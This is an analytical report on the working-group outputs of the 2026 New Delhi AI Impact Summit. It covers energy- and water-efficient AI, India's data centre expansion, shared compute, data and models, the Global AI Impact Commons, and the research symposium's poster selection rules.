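The group's main policy text is the Voluntary Guiding Principles on Resilient, Innovative, and Efficient AI. Twenty-two countries back its ten principles, according to the Coalition for Sustainable AI, an informal network that President Macron launched at the Paris summit. India is one of the 22. The principles cover at least resource use, access, measurement and public purchasing.

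Governments promote "resource-conscious" and "energy-efficient" AI systems, but both terms can be interpreted broadly. A very large model may be efficient for its size and still use far more electricity than a simple task requires.

The second subject, access, usually fits with the first. A model that needs less computing power can run on cheaper machines, including ones that a school or clinic already owns. The two aims can conflict when efficiency depends on new specialised chips, which poorer countries may be unable to afford. The working group suggests in its playbook that these countries rent such chips through cloud services, but this again makes them dependent on a supplier.

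Singh and colleagues report that the principles support developing metrics for AI's efficiency, particularly its use of energy and water. This suggests that governments have not yet agreed on such metrics, and the principles do not supply one that a regulator could use now.

Under the fourth and most practical subject, countries are "encouraged to consider" policies such as using public procurement to spread efficient hardware and AI models, according to a Coalition for Sustainable AI presentation that quotes the text. Governments can set efficiency conditions as customers, as they can with safety tests. But an official choosing between two chatbots needs comparable figures for their energy use, so this principle depends on progress with the metrics. The Coalition planned to launch a guide to buying sustainable AI in the second half of 2026.

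The principles are voluntary, so they do not require anyone to report energy or water use. Neither the Coalition nor Carnegie India mentions a numerical target in them. In an essay for the collection by Singh and colleagues, Adarsh Ranjan of Carnegie India calls them "an international commitment to a normative standard". This description overstates the principles, in which governments only encourage one another to consider buying efficient products.

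Governments used slightly more supportive language for the principles than for most of the other outputs in the New Delhi Declaration. In the text from India's Ministry of External Affairs, they "recognize" that the principles "would guide us" towards resilient and efficient systems, but only "take note of" the playbook, which they describe as a reference resource.

### The infrastructure playbook

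The playbook is much more detailed than the principles. The group prepared it with the consulting firm Dalberg, using expert consultations and written responses from countries and international organisations. Its foreword credits only France as India's partner, so the United Arab Emirates probably never took up its planned role.

The Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency Working Group identifies a shortage of clean, reliable power as one of two main constraints on AI's growth. A company can build a large data centre in six months to three years, but the transmission lines and grid connections for wind or solar power can take a decade or more, so operators often turn to fossil fuels in the meantime. Data centres worldwide used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5% of all electricity used, and the group expects them to use about 945 by 2030.

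The second constraint is location. Companies prefer to build near customers and good network connections, often in cities that are already short of water. About 43% of the world's data centres are in areas of high water stress. The group expects AI data centres to use 11 times as much water in 2028 as in 2024. The group covered water and land, taking the local effects of data centres considerably more seriously than the organisers had in their background note.

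The group proposes 24 solutions, starting with how officials choose a model. They should first decide what the system is for and how fast and reliable it must be. Developers can then shrink the model in several ways. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one, pruning removes parts of a model that contribute little, and quantisation stores its numbers less precisely. DistilBERT, a distilled version of a Google language model, is 40% smaller and 60% faster than the original but keeps 97% of its accuracy.

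Other solutions involve the data centre and the grid. Operators can cap the power that chips draw. In research at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, this cut energy use by 12–15% and made jobs take only about 3% longer. Operators can also cool chips with liquid or send waste heat to nearby buildings. When work isn't urgent, they can delay it until more clean power is available. This is often possible for training runs, which can wait a few hours, but not for services that answer patients' questions.

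The group then divides countries into four types by their supply of clean, reliable power and their other resources, such as capital, skills, land and water.

| Type of country | Clean, reliable power | Other resources | Main advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Energy Accelerators | Limited | Strong | Use demand from AI to pay for clean power and better grids |
| AI Scalers | Strong | Strong | Expand AI and clean power together |
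| Clean Power Players | Strong | Limited | Host data centres in return for local benefits |
| AI Foundation Builders | Limited | Limited | Start with small models and useful services, then build infrastructure |

For countries with the weakest grids, the group recommends training large models on computers abroad or at a regional centre, and running small ones locally. This is sensible, but these countries would continue to rely on others for the most demanding work.

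The playbook includes power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A score of 1.5 means cooling and other support use half as much energy as the computing equipment, and a perfect score is 1. The playbook also includes measures of water use and carbon emissions per unit of computing energy. These measures are useful for comparing buildings, but a data centre with an excellent PUE could still be running a wasteful model.

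The playbook's numerical targets are examples from particular countries. France wants its largest data centres to reach a PUE of 1.20 in 2030, and Singapore wants to lower the water used per megawatt-hour from 2.2 to 2.0 cubic metres. The group sets no common target for its members.

The group's advice on reporting varies by type of country. It generally proposes "standardised non-binding methods" for measuring and reporting energy use and emissions, along with public registries of data centres. It recommends that governments of Clean Power Players require operators to report their efficiency, but suggests only non-binding disclosure frameworks for AI-Energy Accelerators. India, which led the group, seems to be an AI-Energy Accelerator because it has plenty of engineers and investors but a strained grid, so the softer advice would apply to it.

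The examples show that governments can do more. The EU requires data centres above 500 kilowatts to disclose their energy and water use every year. Germany sets minimum efficiency standards, and Ireland requires new data centres to provide generation or storage to match the capacity they request. Each acted through its own laws or rules, and the playbook does not oblige anyone to copy them.

### India's data centre forecast

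India's plans are a good test of this voluntary approach. The government's Press Information Bureau forecasts that data centre capacity will grow roughly 9.6 times, from about 960 megawatts to 9.2 gigawatts by 2030. Ranjan expects a sixfold increase, from about 1.5 gigawatts in 2025 to 9 gigawatts by 2030. The government may have used an older starting point. The two forecasts for 2030 are close, and that figure matters more for the grid.

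More efficient buildings would offset only a small part of this growth. If the official figures describe the power available to computing equipment, and average PUE fell from 1.5 to France's target of 1.20, each unit of computing would need a fifth less electricity overall, but total demand at full load would still rise about 7.7 times. More efficient models would let companies do more with the same 9.2 gigawatts, but would reduce that capacity only if companies decided to build less.

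Ranjan expects data centres' share of India's electricity use to rise from under 1% to about 3% by 2030. That is manageable for the country as a whole, but most of the data centres are in or around Mumbai, Hyderabad, Delhi, Bengaluru and Chennai. A very large site can need almost a gigawatt and its own high-voltage substation. Ranjan warns that without a national plan for grid connections, utilities could build in the wrong places and pass the cost on to other customers.

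India lost 16.64% of its electricity in transmission and distribution in the financial year 2023–24, compared with a global average of 6–8%. At that rate, utilities have to generate about 120 units to deliver 100. Supplying large data centres directly from high-voltage lines would probably waste less, but the centres would still compete with homes and factories for electricity. Data centre operators already use diesel generators when the grid fails.

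Water may be the harder problem. In 2019 a government think tank estimated that almost 600 million Indians lived with high to extreme water stress, and the five main data centre locations are among the country's cities with the least available water. Ranjan expects data centres to use 358 billion litres in 2030, up from 150 billion in 2025. Extreme heat would increase demand for cooling in the months when households need the most water and electricity.

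The water figures are also very uncertain. Ranjan puts annual consumption at 25.5 million litres per megawatt, but the working group's example of a typical large data centre works out to only 2.8 million. Ranjan also gives a total of 150 billion litres for 1.5 gigawatts, although at 25.5 million litres per megawatt the total would be about 38 billion. Climate, cooling methods and the water used in power stations could explain some of the differences. A city can't plan its water supply with estimates this far apart, which is a strong practical argument for making operators report how much water they use.

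When Ranjan wrote in April 2026, India had no such general requirement and no national policy governing the construction and operation of data centres. Its rules on environmental impact assessments did not explicitly cover them. MeitY's 2023 green data centre guidelines are advisory. The ministry also drafted a national data centre policy in 2020, which the government never formally adopted, and circulated a new draft to industry in August 2025 without publishing it. Many states offer cheap land, subsidies or lower electricity tariffs to attract data centres, but few mention sustainability.

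There are good economic reasons to build more data centres in India. The country generates nearly 20% of the world's data but has only about 3% of its data centre capacity, and local data centres could support Indian companies and keep sensitive information in the country. Some investors also plan to supply their own clean power. Adani Enterprises has promised $100 billion for data centres powered by renewable energy by 2035.

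The government could still attach conditions to the benefits it offers. Its 2026–27 budget gave a long tax holiday to cloud companies that use Indian infrastructure, which it could have linked to efficiency or water reporting. The playbook recommends a similar approach, with incentives for proven efficiency and phased grid access for projects that meet measurable standards. MeitY's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, wrote one of the playbook's forewords, and his ministry is responsible for the draft data centre policy. That policy will show much more clearly than the international principles whether India intends to follow its own group's advice.

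### A contest to shrink AI models

The group's most visible follow-up in 2026 was a competition. France, India, UNESCO and the Coalition for Sustainable AI launched it in New Delhi on 20 February, according to the Coalition's *Resilient AI Challenge*. Teams received one of three freely available models to compress: one from Mistral that turns speech into text, one from Google that describes images, and one from the Indian company Sarvam that works with text.

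Unlike the principles, the contest had a clear measure of success. A compressed model first had to reach a set level of accuracy, because anyone can save energy by making a model worse. The organisers then compared the models' energy use on identical hardware, and the most efficient model in each category won.

The organisers announced the winners in Geneva on 8 July. They were teams from an Indian military engineering college, two Chinese research institutions and the French consulting firm Wavestone. Wavestone (2026) reports a 45% "resource optimization" with no loss of performance. The result shows that engineers can still save a lot on existing models, but a compressed model saves resources only if a company uses it in a real service.

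Common measures for the whole industry are more likely to come from standards bodies. The engineering association IEEE is developing a framework for reporting AI's computing use, emissions and water consumption. France is coordinating with IEEE, the International Organization for Standardization and the UN's telecommunication agency to avoid conflicting standards. They published an approach for the Paris summit and updated it for New Delhi. This work began before the Indian group existed, but it could eventually supply the metrics the principles call for.

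### The network of AI for science institutions

The Science group started from unequal access to research. In the background note, the organisers wrote that AI can speed up discoveries and run complex simulations, but many institutions lack the tools, infrastructure and partners to use it. They wanted more cooperation with researchers in the Global South and open research across disciplines. For example, a university with excellent biologists but no suitable computers might work with one that has computers and needs field data.

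The output was the International Network of AI for Science Institutions. The AI Impact Summit (2026) declaration describes it as a voluntary platform to connect scientific communities and "pool AI research capabilities" among participating institutions. This answers only some of the obvious questions about how it would work:

- **Who may join:** The members are to be institutions rather than governments, but the declaration includes no admission rules.
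- **What they share:** "Capabilities" could mean researchers' time, datasets, models or computing power. Governments did not specify which of these members would have to offer, if any.
- **Who coordinates:** The declaration names no secretariat, host or source of money.
- **Who has joined:** It lists the governments that endorsed the text, but no members of the network.

The second question matters most. Sharing expertise takes relatively few resources, whereas sharing a supercomputer uses time that its owner's researchers also want. Institutions with the best equipment have little reason to share much of it unless they are paid or get something else valuable in return. A different working group covered wider access to compute.

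Governments also dropped some of the organisers' original language. The passage on science doesn't mention responsible use or open research, and it refers to "countries" and "regions" instead of the Global South. Governments did recognise that removing "structural barriers" and providing more research infrastructure can help, which is close to the original problem, but they left the solution to whichever institutions choose to take part.

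IndiaAI lists the network among the summit's outcomes. By December 2026 there was little public information about who its members were or what they had shared. A research network can take a year or two to organise, so this doesn't mean it has failed. The existing scientific partnerships of Canada and Singapore, the group's partner countries, would be an obvious place to start.

### Mumbai and the role of Canada's IDRC

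The group held its hybrid meeting in Mumbai on 8 January 2026, just under six weeks before it had to present its work. The conclave gave India, Canada and Singapore a chance to discuss this work in person before the summit.

Canada co-chaired the group and relied on the International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a public body that funds research in developing countries. IDRC describes its role as supporting Canada, although in places it calls itself the co-chair, a position that countries held. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, led the delegation to New Delhi, and IDRC's president, Julie Delahanty, also attended.

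IDRC was a natural choice for a group concerned with research in poorer countries because it already runs AI for Development, a partnership with the British foreign ministry that supports local experts working on problems in their own countries. IDRC and its research partners took part in more than 30 sessions during the summit week, which gave the group useful links to researchers and funders.

Most of the sessions that IDRC highlighted covered other subjects, such as languages, AI safety, social empowerment and evidence that AI helps people. The session on the group's own results was scheduled for 30 minutes. IDRC's selection reflects its own interests, but it also suggests that the organisers understood "science" broadly. For IDRC, testing whether an AI tutor improves children's reading is as much AI research as using a model to find a new material.

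### Climate resilience and the place of science

The organisers put scientific discovery under the planet theme because they saw AI changing how people understand and influence the "biological systems that sustain humanity". This reasoning fits climate research and ecology well, but particle physics and mathematics much less. The science group's concern with unequal access would have fitted equally well under the progress theme.

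The Indian government put some of its climate work under science. In February, the Press Information Bureau listed only weather forecasting and electricity planning as specific uses of AI under science. India's weather service combines AI with other models to predict rainfall, lightning, fog and fires, and is developing an AI adviser for farmers. The planning tool, STELLAR, helps electricity distributors decide how much generation, transmission and storage they need.

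The planet theme had also included a promise to use AI for climate resilience, which usually means helping people cope with floods, heat and drought. The working group with "resilience" in its name instead defines it in its playbook as the ability of AI systems, and the infrastructure and institutions behind them, to absorb rapid growth, adapt and keep working. The group acknowledges that AI can improve disaster response and emissions monitoring, but its 24 solutions mainly address AI's own demand for resources.

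IndiaAI lists a separate document, "AI and Climate", among 12 outcomes of the summit, alongside texts on child safety and human flourishing. None of these three topics has its own working group. The declaration does not mention the climate document or contain the word "climate", so governments took no position on the document by endorsing the declaration.

The document is easy to confuse with *AI and Climate Action in India* (2026), a backgrounder that India's Press Information Bureau (PIB) published on the summit's first day. The backgrounder describes India's own projects, including weather forecasts for nearly all villages and a six-kilometre-resolution forecasting system. These national programmes are substantial achievements, and better warnings can save lives, but other countries would need their own weather data and local knowledge to reproduce them.

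The summit also had a main event on climate resilience, *AI Solutions for Climate Resilience*, which covered early warnings, adaptation and cleaner power grids. Its organisers planned to present the Green AI Learning initiative, which connects AI institutions and start-ups with large companies looking for solutions. The initiative could lead to useful projects, but it was not an agreement between governments.

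Before the summit, *People, Planet, Progress*, a post on the OECD's AI website, called on governments to use the meeting to agree on ways to make AI computing more sustainable. It suggested including AI in the climate frameworks countries already use to account for their emissions. In New Delhi, governments agreed only that energy-efficient AI is important, which they can support without accounting for AI's emissions.

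## Access to AI resources and the sharing of proven uses

The plan for a science network did not settle who would supply the computers that many researchers lack. The Democratizing AI Resources group was responsible for that problem, and in October 2025 the Press Information Bureau (2025) described its purpose as fair access to data, compute, models and critical infrastructure. The AI for Economic Growth and Social Good group assumed that many useful AI systems already exist and tried to help more countries copy the ones that work.

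### Compute, data and models

The group dealt with three main resources: compute, data and models. Before the summit, the Indian government's Press Information Bureau argued that access to them increasingly determines "who can innovate, compete and govern effectively".

Compute is scarce in most countries mainly because it is expensive. Few organisations outside the United States and China can pay for the thousands of chips needed to train a large model. Data accumulates at the companies with the most users, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun told a summit panel that high-quality data is concentrated in proprietary systems, according to Digital Watch's *The Foundation of AI Democratizing Compute Data Infrastructure*. Models are easier to get, since many developers let anyone download theirs, but adapting one to Yoruba or to Kenyan law still takes data and compute.

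The panellists disagreed about the main obstacle. Saurabh Garg, the Indian co-chair of the resources group, named access to open models and AI literacy, and thought countries might acquire infrastructure over time. At another session, he called compute "today's defining barrier", according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026). Both can be true, since a country needs compute to train a large model of its own but can hardly use AI at all without a suitable model and people who understand it. The lack of models and skills is much cheaper to fix than the lack of compute.

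Another difference between these resources is that India still has a dataset or model after letting Kenya copy it, whereas an hour of GPU time can be used only once. Singh and Garg trace the group's approach to India's digital identity and payment systems, where an extra user costs the state almost nothing. That experience is a good guide to sharing data and models but a poor one for compute, because somebody has to pay for every hour.

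### The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI

The group's main text is the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through an economy, and "democratic" here means the technology should reach everyone. Singh and colleagues describe the Charter as a voluntary framework with three aims.

Endorsers first agree to promote access to "foundational AI resources", meaning compute, data and models. A government could do this without offering computing time to anyone abroad, for example by publishing a dataset of crop diseases or paying for a computer that its universities share.

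The second aim is to support locally relevant innovation, for example with grants for start-ups that work on local languages, crops or laws. Most governments with an AI policy already do some of this, so agreeing to the aim would require little new action from them. It doesn't oblige foreign companies to open their models or adapt them for small markets.

Endorsers also say they will strengthen "resilient AI ecosystems", the vaguest of the three aims. A country that rents all its compute from one American company might take resilience to mean having a second supplier, while another could meet the same aim by training more engineers or buying better backup generators. Singh and colleagues mention no sum of money, amount of compute or deadline for any of the aims.

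Published counts of the endorsers differ. Kulkarni, writing on 5 April 2026, counts 22 countries, while Singh and colleagues, writing on 30 April, count 25 "countries and international organizations". The most likely explanation is that the later figure includes three organisations, though more governments may also have joined during April. Twenty-five is the better figure for the total because it is more recent and covers both countries and organisations.

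Neither source names the Charter's endorsers, so it is unclear from the counts whether they include the United States or China, the two countries with the most compute to share. Most governments had not endorsed it. At least 67 of the 92 endorsers of the New Delhi Declaration were missing, as were at least six of the more than 30 countries in Garg's own group.

*Developments in the internet governance environment in February 2026* (2026), by DENIC, the registry for German internet addresses, reports that governments did not adopt the Charter by consensus. The declaration only takes note of it. Because the Charter was optional, its 25 endorsers could have promised one another far more than 92 would accept, but they chose a non-binding framework.

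The Charter's most obvious omission is money. UN Secretary-General António Guterres used the summit to call for a $3 billion Global Fund for AI, according to *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), a brief from South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries. The fund would pay for a minimum level of skills, data capacity and affordable compute in every country. Endorsing the Charter doesn't commit a government to contribute to the fund.

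### Access or agency

India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters that the whole world had accepted the idea of democratising AI resources so that the technology "can reach everyone in society", according to Millennium Post's *AI for All*. Garg reported from the group's consultations that most countries want agency in AI, meaning some control over it, as well as access.

Vilas Dhar, who heads a foundation that promotes AI for public purposes, objected to the word "diffusion" at the compute session. He said it resembled trickle-down economics, because it suggests that capacity concentrated in a few places will somehow benefit everyone else. He wanted institutions to intervene. The Charter's supporters could reply that the word "democratic" is there to require such intervention, but they have left each government to decide whether to intervene.

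Tech Policy Press' *What the India AI Summit Leaders Declaration Means* warns that sharing more can also benefit large AI companies, which can use open software and open data for free although volunteers do much of the work on both. It recommends more public investment, like that of Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which pays for the maintenance of open-source software.

Martin Tisné, the founder of Current AI, made a similar point at the compute session. He said that companies fund the best-known open-source projects, while the critical components beneath them often rely on unpaid work. This weakens the case for free access but does not justify closing the software. Closing it would hurt a small country more than a large company, which can afford to write its own.

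### What India charges for compute

India's compute programme lets start-ups and researchers use the country's public GPUs and 1,050 TPUs (AI chips designed by Google) through a government portal. The Press Information Bureau puts the subsidised price at under 100 rupees an hour, compared with global rates of more than 200.

A start-up that needs 64 GPUs for 30 days to adapt a speech model would use 46,080 GPU-hours (64 × 24 × 30). It would pay at most 4.6 million rupees (about $50,000) at the official Indian price, compared with at least 9.2 million at the quoted global price. That difference could easily determine whether a small company attempts the project.

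The government doesn't specify which chips it is comparing. A new GPU can do several times as much work in an hour as an old one, so the saving is real only if both prices are for similar hardware. A low price also helps only those who get access, and the official figures don't include waiting times or the share of applicants who receive what they request.

The IndiaAI Mission pays part of the difference. If all 38,000 GPUs ran all year, every 10 rupees of subsidy per GPU-hour would cost about 3.3 billion rupees. The Mission has roughly 46 billion rupees for compute over five years. At an illustrative subsidy of 50 rupees an hour, that would last less than three years with the present chips and about one year with the 100,000 that India wants. GPUs stand idle some of the time, so the money would last longer than this, but it would still run out fairly soon. India was adding another 20,000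 GPUs after the summit, according to Kulkarni.

Data and models cost less to provide. The government's AIKosh platform offered over 7,400 datasets and 273 models in early February, and a later count by the Press Information Bureau lists more than 9,500 datasets and still 273 models. Neither count is much evidence of quality. Still, India could open the collection to other countries where privacy and ownership rules permit.

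### Why cheap compute stops at the border

Other countries' compute needs may be smaller than they sound. Shikoh Gitau, a technology entrepreneur who works on Africa's digital development, told the session that the continent requires 2.5 million GPU-hours a year and has access to about 5% of that. About 285 GPUs running all year could meet this need. India's public pool could, in principle, supply the full 2.5 million hours in less than three days. Even at 200 rupees an hour, those hours would cost only a little over $5 million.

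Gitau's estimate probably reflects what African developers are ready to use now, rather than what they would use if chips were plentiful. She expects demand to reach 7.5 million hours over the next three years. But if the current need is close to 2.5 million, the cost of computing time can't be the only obstacle.

One obstacle is political, because an Indian minister can defend a subsidy for a start-up in Pune more easily than for one in Nairobi, especially if Indian teams are still waiting for chips. Another government could pay the full price, but the subsidy is much of what makes the Indian offer attractive.

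Data rules may be harder to get around. Shaun Seow, head of the Philanthropy Asia Alliance, told the session that many countries require organisations to process data within their borders. A hospital under such a rule can't send patient records to a GPU in Mumbai, however cheap the GPU is. Tisné called the lack of innovation in sharing data while protecting privacy "a complete tragedy". Better methods might let the hospital train a model without exporting the records, though this would still require a computer near the data.

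Seow also thought that delay made shared compute impractical, because a signal takes 50 to 100 milliseconds to travel between India and Indonesia. This seems too pessimistic for training, since a tenth of a second's delay barely affects a job that runs for 30 days, provided that all its chips are in the same data centre. Delay does matter for live conversation and for splitting one training job between countries.

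India also depends on others for its chips. In an essay for the collection by Singh and colleagues, Konark Bhandari argues that the country should look for bottlenecks in the supply chain, build capacity in areas such as packaging and testing processors, and use that strength in negotiations, rather than attempt a "sovereignty moonshot". If India needs such leverage to secure its own chips, it can hardly guarantee a supply to Kenya.

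Some countries would also struggle to use more compute. Nigeria ranks highest on Gitau's index of compute demand but has problems with electricity and institutional capacity. Tisné warned of "white elephant" data centres that stand half empty because nobody has suitable data, models or staff. Dhar asked whether poorer countries should put compute ahead of supplying energy to their people. Renting avoids some of this waste, since a government can stop if nobody uses the service.

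Seow suggested instead that organisations pool their demand and bargain with cloud companies for lower prices. This would be quicker than building a shared computer, and a cloud company with local data centres could satisfy the data rules. It would not increase agency, because the organisations would still depend on the same suppliers. Gitau's approach is compatible with either option. She had used her figures to negotiate with the UN Development Programme in Italy for 1.5 million GPU-hours, which would cover 60% of Africa's estimated need for a year.

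### MAITRI

The group's practical answer was a platform called MAITRI (Multi-Stakeholder AI for Trusted and Resilient Infrastructure), which means "friendship" in Hindi. Garg described it as a digital public good that countries could adopt, customise and build on. It is modular, so a government could use the part for datasets without the part for compute.

The plan has six "pillars": compute, capability, collaboration, connectivity, compliance and context. Compliance covers governance that people can trust, and context covers adapting AI to local conditions. For compute, Garg spoke of raising utilisation and lowering transaction costs. A platform might do this by finding users for idle GPUs and offering those users a standard contract. That would be useful, but it wouldn't remove the obstacles to moving data or settle who pays.

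On 20 February, two days after the working groups presented their outputs, Garg launched a report on opening up computational resources, according to the Government of India's *AI Resources Must Be Directed Towards Clearly Defined Public-Interest Outcomes*. The report was still a working version when the summit ended, and its researchers, who had helped the working group, invited comments over the following months.

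In the podcast with Singh, published on 15 May, Garg said the main work was only beginning. That month, the summit website's list of outcomes, IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, included the Charter but not MAITRI. By December 2026 there was little public sign that the platform was running or that any country had obtained compute through it.

### From pilot to everyday service

The economic growth group worked on a different problem, that many AI projects for health, farming or schools do well in a small trial but are not used more widely. IndiaAI calls this the "pilot-to-scale" gap and blames it on uneven resources, scattered innovation, systems that don't work together and poor incentives.

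Trials run under unusually favorable conditions. A donor may pay for the software, the developers can visit when something breaks, and the clinics that take part have usually volunteered. A ministry that wants the same tool in 5,000 clinics needs a permanent budget, since donors often have more reason to fund new ideas than to keep funding old ones. It also needs a way to buy the software, staff to maintain it and a connection to existing patient records.

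Other governments then repeat the work because they don't know about the first trial or can't tell why it succeeded. The group wanted them to adapt proven systems instead. This would avoid some duplication, but governments would still need the budget and staff to do it.

### How the Global AI Impact Commons works

The group's main output is the Global AI Impact Commons, an online collection of AI uses that have already brought measurable benefits. It is separate from the Trusted AI Commons, which is for testing tools. Singh and colleagues describe the Impact Commons in some detail. They have inside knowledge and an interest in its success because their employer, Carnegie India, was the working group's knowledge partner and contributed to the collection.

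Each entry follows the same format. It describes a project's main outcomes, the measures behind them and the organisations involved. It also lists the technical, financial and human resources needed for a successful launch, and assesses how far the project could suit other places. An official could therefore compare two tutoring systems and see, for example, that the one with better outcomes needs twice as many trained teachers.

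It is less clear how a project gets into the collection. Singh and colleagues write that the organisers will have to verify future submissions, so outside projects will presumably be able to apply. They don't explain who may submit a project, who checks the figures or what evidence is enough. These omissions matter because a standard format makes entries look equally reliable, even when one rests on a careful trial and another on a company's estimate.

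The UN's telecommunication agency, ITU, has published a clearer procedure for a similar collection. Its *AI for Good Innovate for Impact* reports that a call for AI uses drew 234 submissions from 32 countries. Assessors scored them for clarity and completeness, justification, fit with the programme's aims and performance against specific measures, with a fixed weight for each. Applicants and readers therefore know how submissions are judged, though the scoring wouldn't catch every exaggerated result.

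The GPAI network also has a competing project. The OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community* describes plans for an open platform to "collect, test and share" good practices, including examples of AI use. India is a GPAI member, so the two projects could reasonably exchange entries. Otherwise officials will have to search several collections, and developers will have to submit the same tool to each one.

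The summit's six casebooks describe over 170 AI systems already in use, according to Kulkarni. Turning these into full entries for the Commons would be a good start, though someone would have to check the claims and add each system's running costs.

### Adalat AI, from India to Africa

Singh and colleagues give Adalat AI as an example of how a listed use might spread. Its software helps Indian courts transcribe hearings. Judges and clerks who would otherwise write down evidence by hand can spend that time on other work, which may help reduce case backlogs.

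According to the entry, the system succeeded partly because it needs only modest resources and because India and some African countries share a history of common law, the legal tradition that Britain spread through its empire. Both make the system easier to move to those countries, where courts are now piloting it. An official there could use the entry to estimate the staff and equipment needed, contact the Indian partners and decide whether a trial was worth the money.

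Shared common law makes the Indian example much more useful in Kenya or Ghana than in Senegal or Mozambique, whose legal systems come from France and Portugal. The speech software also has to cope with local accents and languages, and a mistake in transcribing a witness's evidence can damage a case. A court adopting the tool would therefore need to test its accuracy again on its own hearings, however well it worked in India.

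The African courts are also still at the pilot stage, so Adalat AI shows that a use can spread to another country, which is a real achievement, but not yet that it can expand beyond a pilot there. It's also unclear whether the Commons contributed to the African trials, since the developers may have arranged them before anyone wrote the entry.

### Whether anyone will use it

Singh and colleagues expect maintenance to be the main difficulty for the Commons, as with other digital collections. Someone has to verify new entries, update old ones and revise the categories as AI changes. Singh and colleagues think this requires a permanent institution and stable funding, and warn that the Commons could otherwise become "an unreliable archive".

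This is probably right. An entry about a language model can be out of date within a year because the company has released a successor, changed the price or closed the service. An official who finds two dead links may not come back. Singh and colleagues also want entries from many parts of the Global South, which will take effort because small organisations have less time to document their work.

They suggest including failures too, such as systems that missed their goals, harmed users or closed down. This would make the collection much more informative. Suppose ten countries build similar health chatbots and two succeed. If the Commons lists only those two, their shared features will seem to explain their success, even if the eight failures had the same features.

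Few developers will volunteer to describe a failure, especially while they are looking for customers. Funders have less to lose and could make an honest report a condition of their grants. The Commons could also allow entries without the company's name, though these would be harder to check.

By the end of April 2026 the Commons had at least some entries, but the list of outcomes on the summit's website in May did not include it. By December there was little public information about how many people used the Commons or who paid for its upkeep. There was also little about whether any country had copied a project it found there, which would be the best measure of success.

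### The claim of 30 to 50% more from farms

The Indian government's own evidence on the group's topic shows why reported benefits need checking. In its February explainer, the Press Information Bureau wrote that AI advice tools were improving crop yields and sowing decisions, and that selected deployments in states such as Andhra Pradesh and Maharashtra reported productivity gains of "up to 30–50%", but it cited no study for these claims.

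"Up to" describes the best result rather than the average. If one district out of ten gained 40% and the others gained 5%, the average would be 8.5%, but the government could truthfully report gains of up to 40%. The claim also doesn't define productivity, which could mean harvest per hectare, output per worker or income after costs. A farmer who grows 30% more by spending 30% more on fertiliser may be no better off.

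The government mentions no comparison group either. Good rains can raise yields whether or not a farmer has an app. Farmers who sign up early may also have more land, education or irrigation than their neighbours, and might have done better anyway.

Advice can, for instance, stop someone from sowing just before a dry spell, but it can't supply water or better soil. An average gain of 50% would therefore mean that most farmers had been making very costly mistakes, which is possible in a bad season or on particular fields but unlikely across a whole state. The figures are best treated as unverified reports of the most successful cases.

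In a fairly simple test, researchers could give the tool to randomly chosen villages and compare harvests and costs there with those in similar villages without it over several seasons. If the gain held up, the results would be well worth adding to the Commons.

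## The research symposium of 18 February

The Research Symposium on AI and its Impact took place at Bharat Mandapam on Wednesday 18 February, the day before the leaders' plenary. The IndiaAI Mission ran it with IIIT Hyderabad, a technology institute, which the Indian embassy in Manila listed as co-host and "knowledge partner".

The government announced the symposium on 7 October 2025, according to IANS's *India to host global research symposium on AI and its impact* (2025). Abhishek Singh, the head of the IndiaAI Mission, said it would serve as a "bridge between research, policy, and practice". P. J. Narayanan of IIIT Hyderabad described more modest goals of sharing work and building partnerships.

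Well-known researchers gave keynotes and took part in longer conversations called research dialogues. Others gave short talks on international panels, and a Global South showcase and a poster exhibition included less famous researchers, including students. The discussion topics in NDTV's *100 CEOs, 250 Submissions* match the subjects of six of the seven working groups. Only access to compute, data and models is missing, although many researchers in developing countries would probably name it as their main problem.

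### How the organisers chose the posters

IndiaAI's *Research Symposium on AI and its Impact, 2026* and IIIT Hyderabad's *Global South Showcase* give the rules for the Global South track:

1. The authors had to be based in the Global South, which for this purpose included India.
2. A leading AI conference had to have accepted their work as a regular paper in 2024 or 2025.
3. They had to send an abstract and a link to the paper by 31 October 2025, just over three weeks after the announcement.
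4. The organisers looked for originality, impact, methodological rigour and innovation, and planned to notify authors on 15 December.
5. Successful authors sent in a finished poster by 5 January 2026, for display at the symposium with a short video.

The organisers did not specify who would judge the submissions or how much each quality would count.

On 6 February the technology ministry announced that it had received more than 250 submissions, according to IANS's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The organisers selected 60 posters: 30 for the Global South track, 15 for a showcase of Indian work and 15 by students. The ministry didn't specify which tracks the 250 submissions covered, so the acceptance rate is uncertain. It was less than 24% if they covered all three tracks, or less than 12% if they covered only the Global South track.

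At least half the posters were probably Indian, because IIIT Hyderabad's *Research Symposium on AI and its Impact (RSAI 2026)* describes the student showcase as being for Indian students. Indian authors could also compete with researchers from Africa, Latin America and the rest of Asia for the other 30 poster places.

### What the conference rule left out

Because the symposium required a conference paper, other experts had already reviewed the work, which helped organisers who had only about six weeks to choose. The requirement may also have given a second audience to authors who couldn't get a visa or afford the flight to the original conference.

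But publishing a paper at a leading conference usually requires good computers, experienced supervisors and money for fees. The rule therefore made researchers without these the least likely to qualify, although the Democratizing AI Resources group wanted to help them. It also excluded papers from conference workshops, where newer researchers often start.

The rule also suited the symposium's subject poorly. The organisers wanted to examine how AI is changing economies, institutions and societies, but AI conferences mainly reward new technical methods. Researchers who test whether a farming app raises incomes would normally publish in an economics journal, and this track did not take such papers. A separate seminar on AI for social good suited them better. It covered impact evaluations, and IDRC lists the research organisation J-PAL and the Indian government as its hosts.

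Other meetings have used more open rules. Deep Learning Indaba, an African AI gathering, has a general poster category that any researcher in Africa can enter, and others for datasets and local projects (Deep Learning Indaba's *2026 Posters* (2026)). A session at AAAI 2026, a leading AI conference, accepted abstracts of one or two pages, including case studies and personal experiences of inclusive research (EGSAI's *Empowering Global South AI*). Such rules let in work of more uneven quality, which is less of a problem in a poster session than in a journal.

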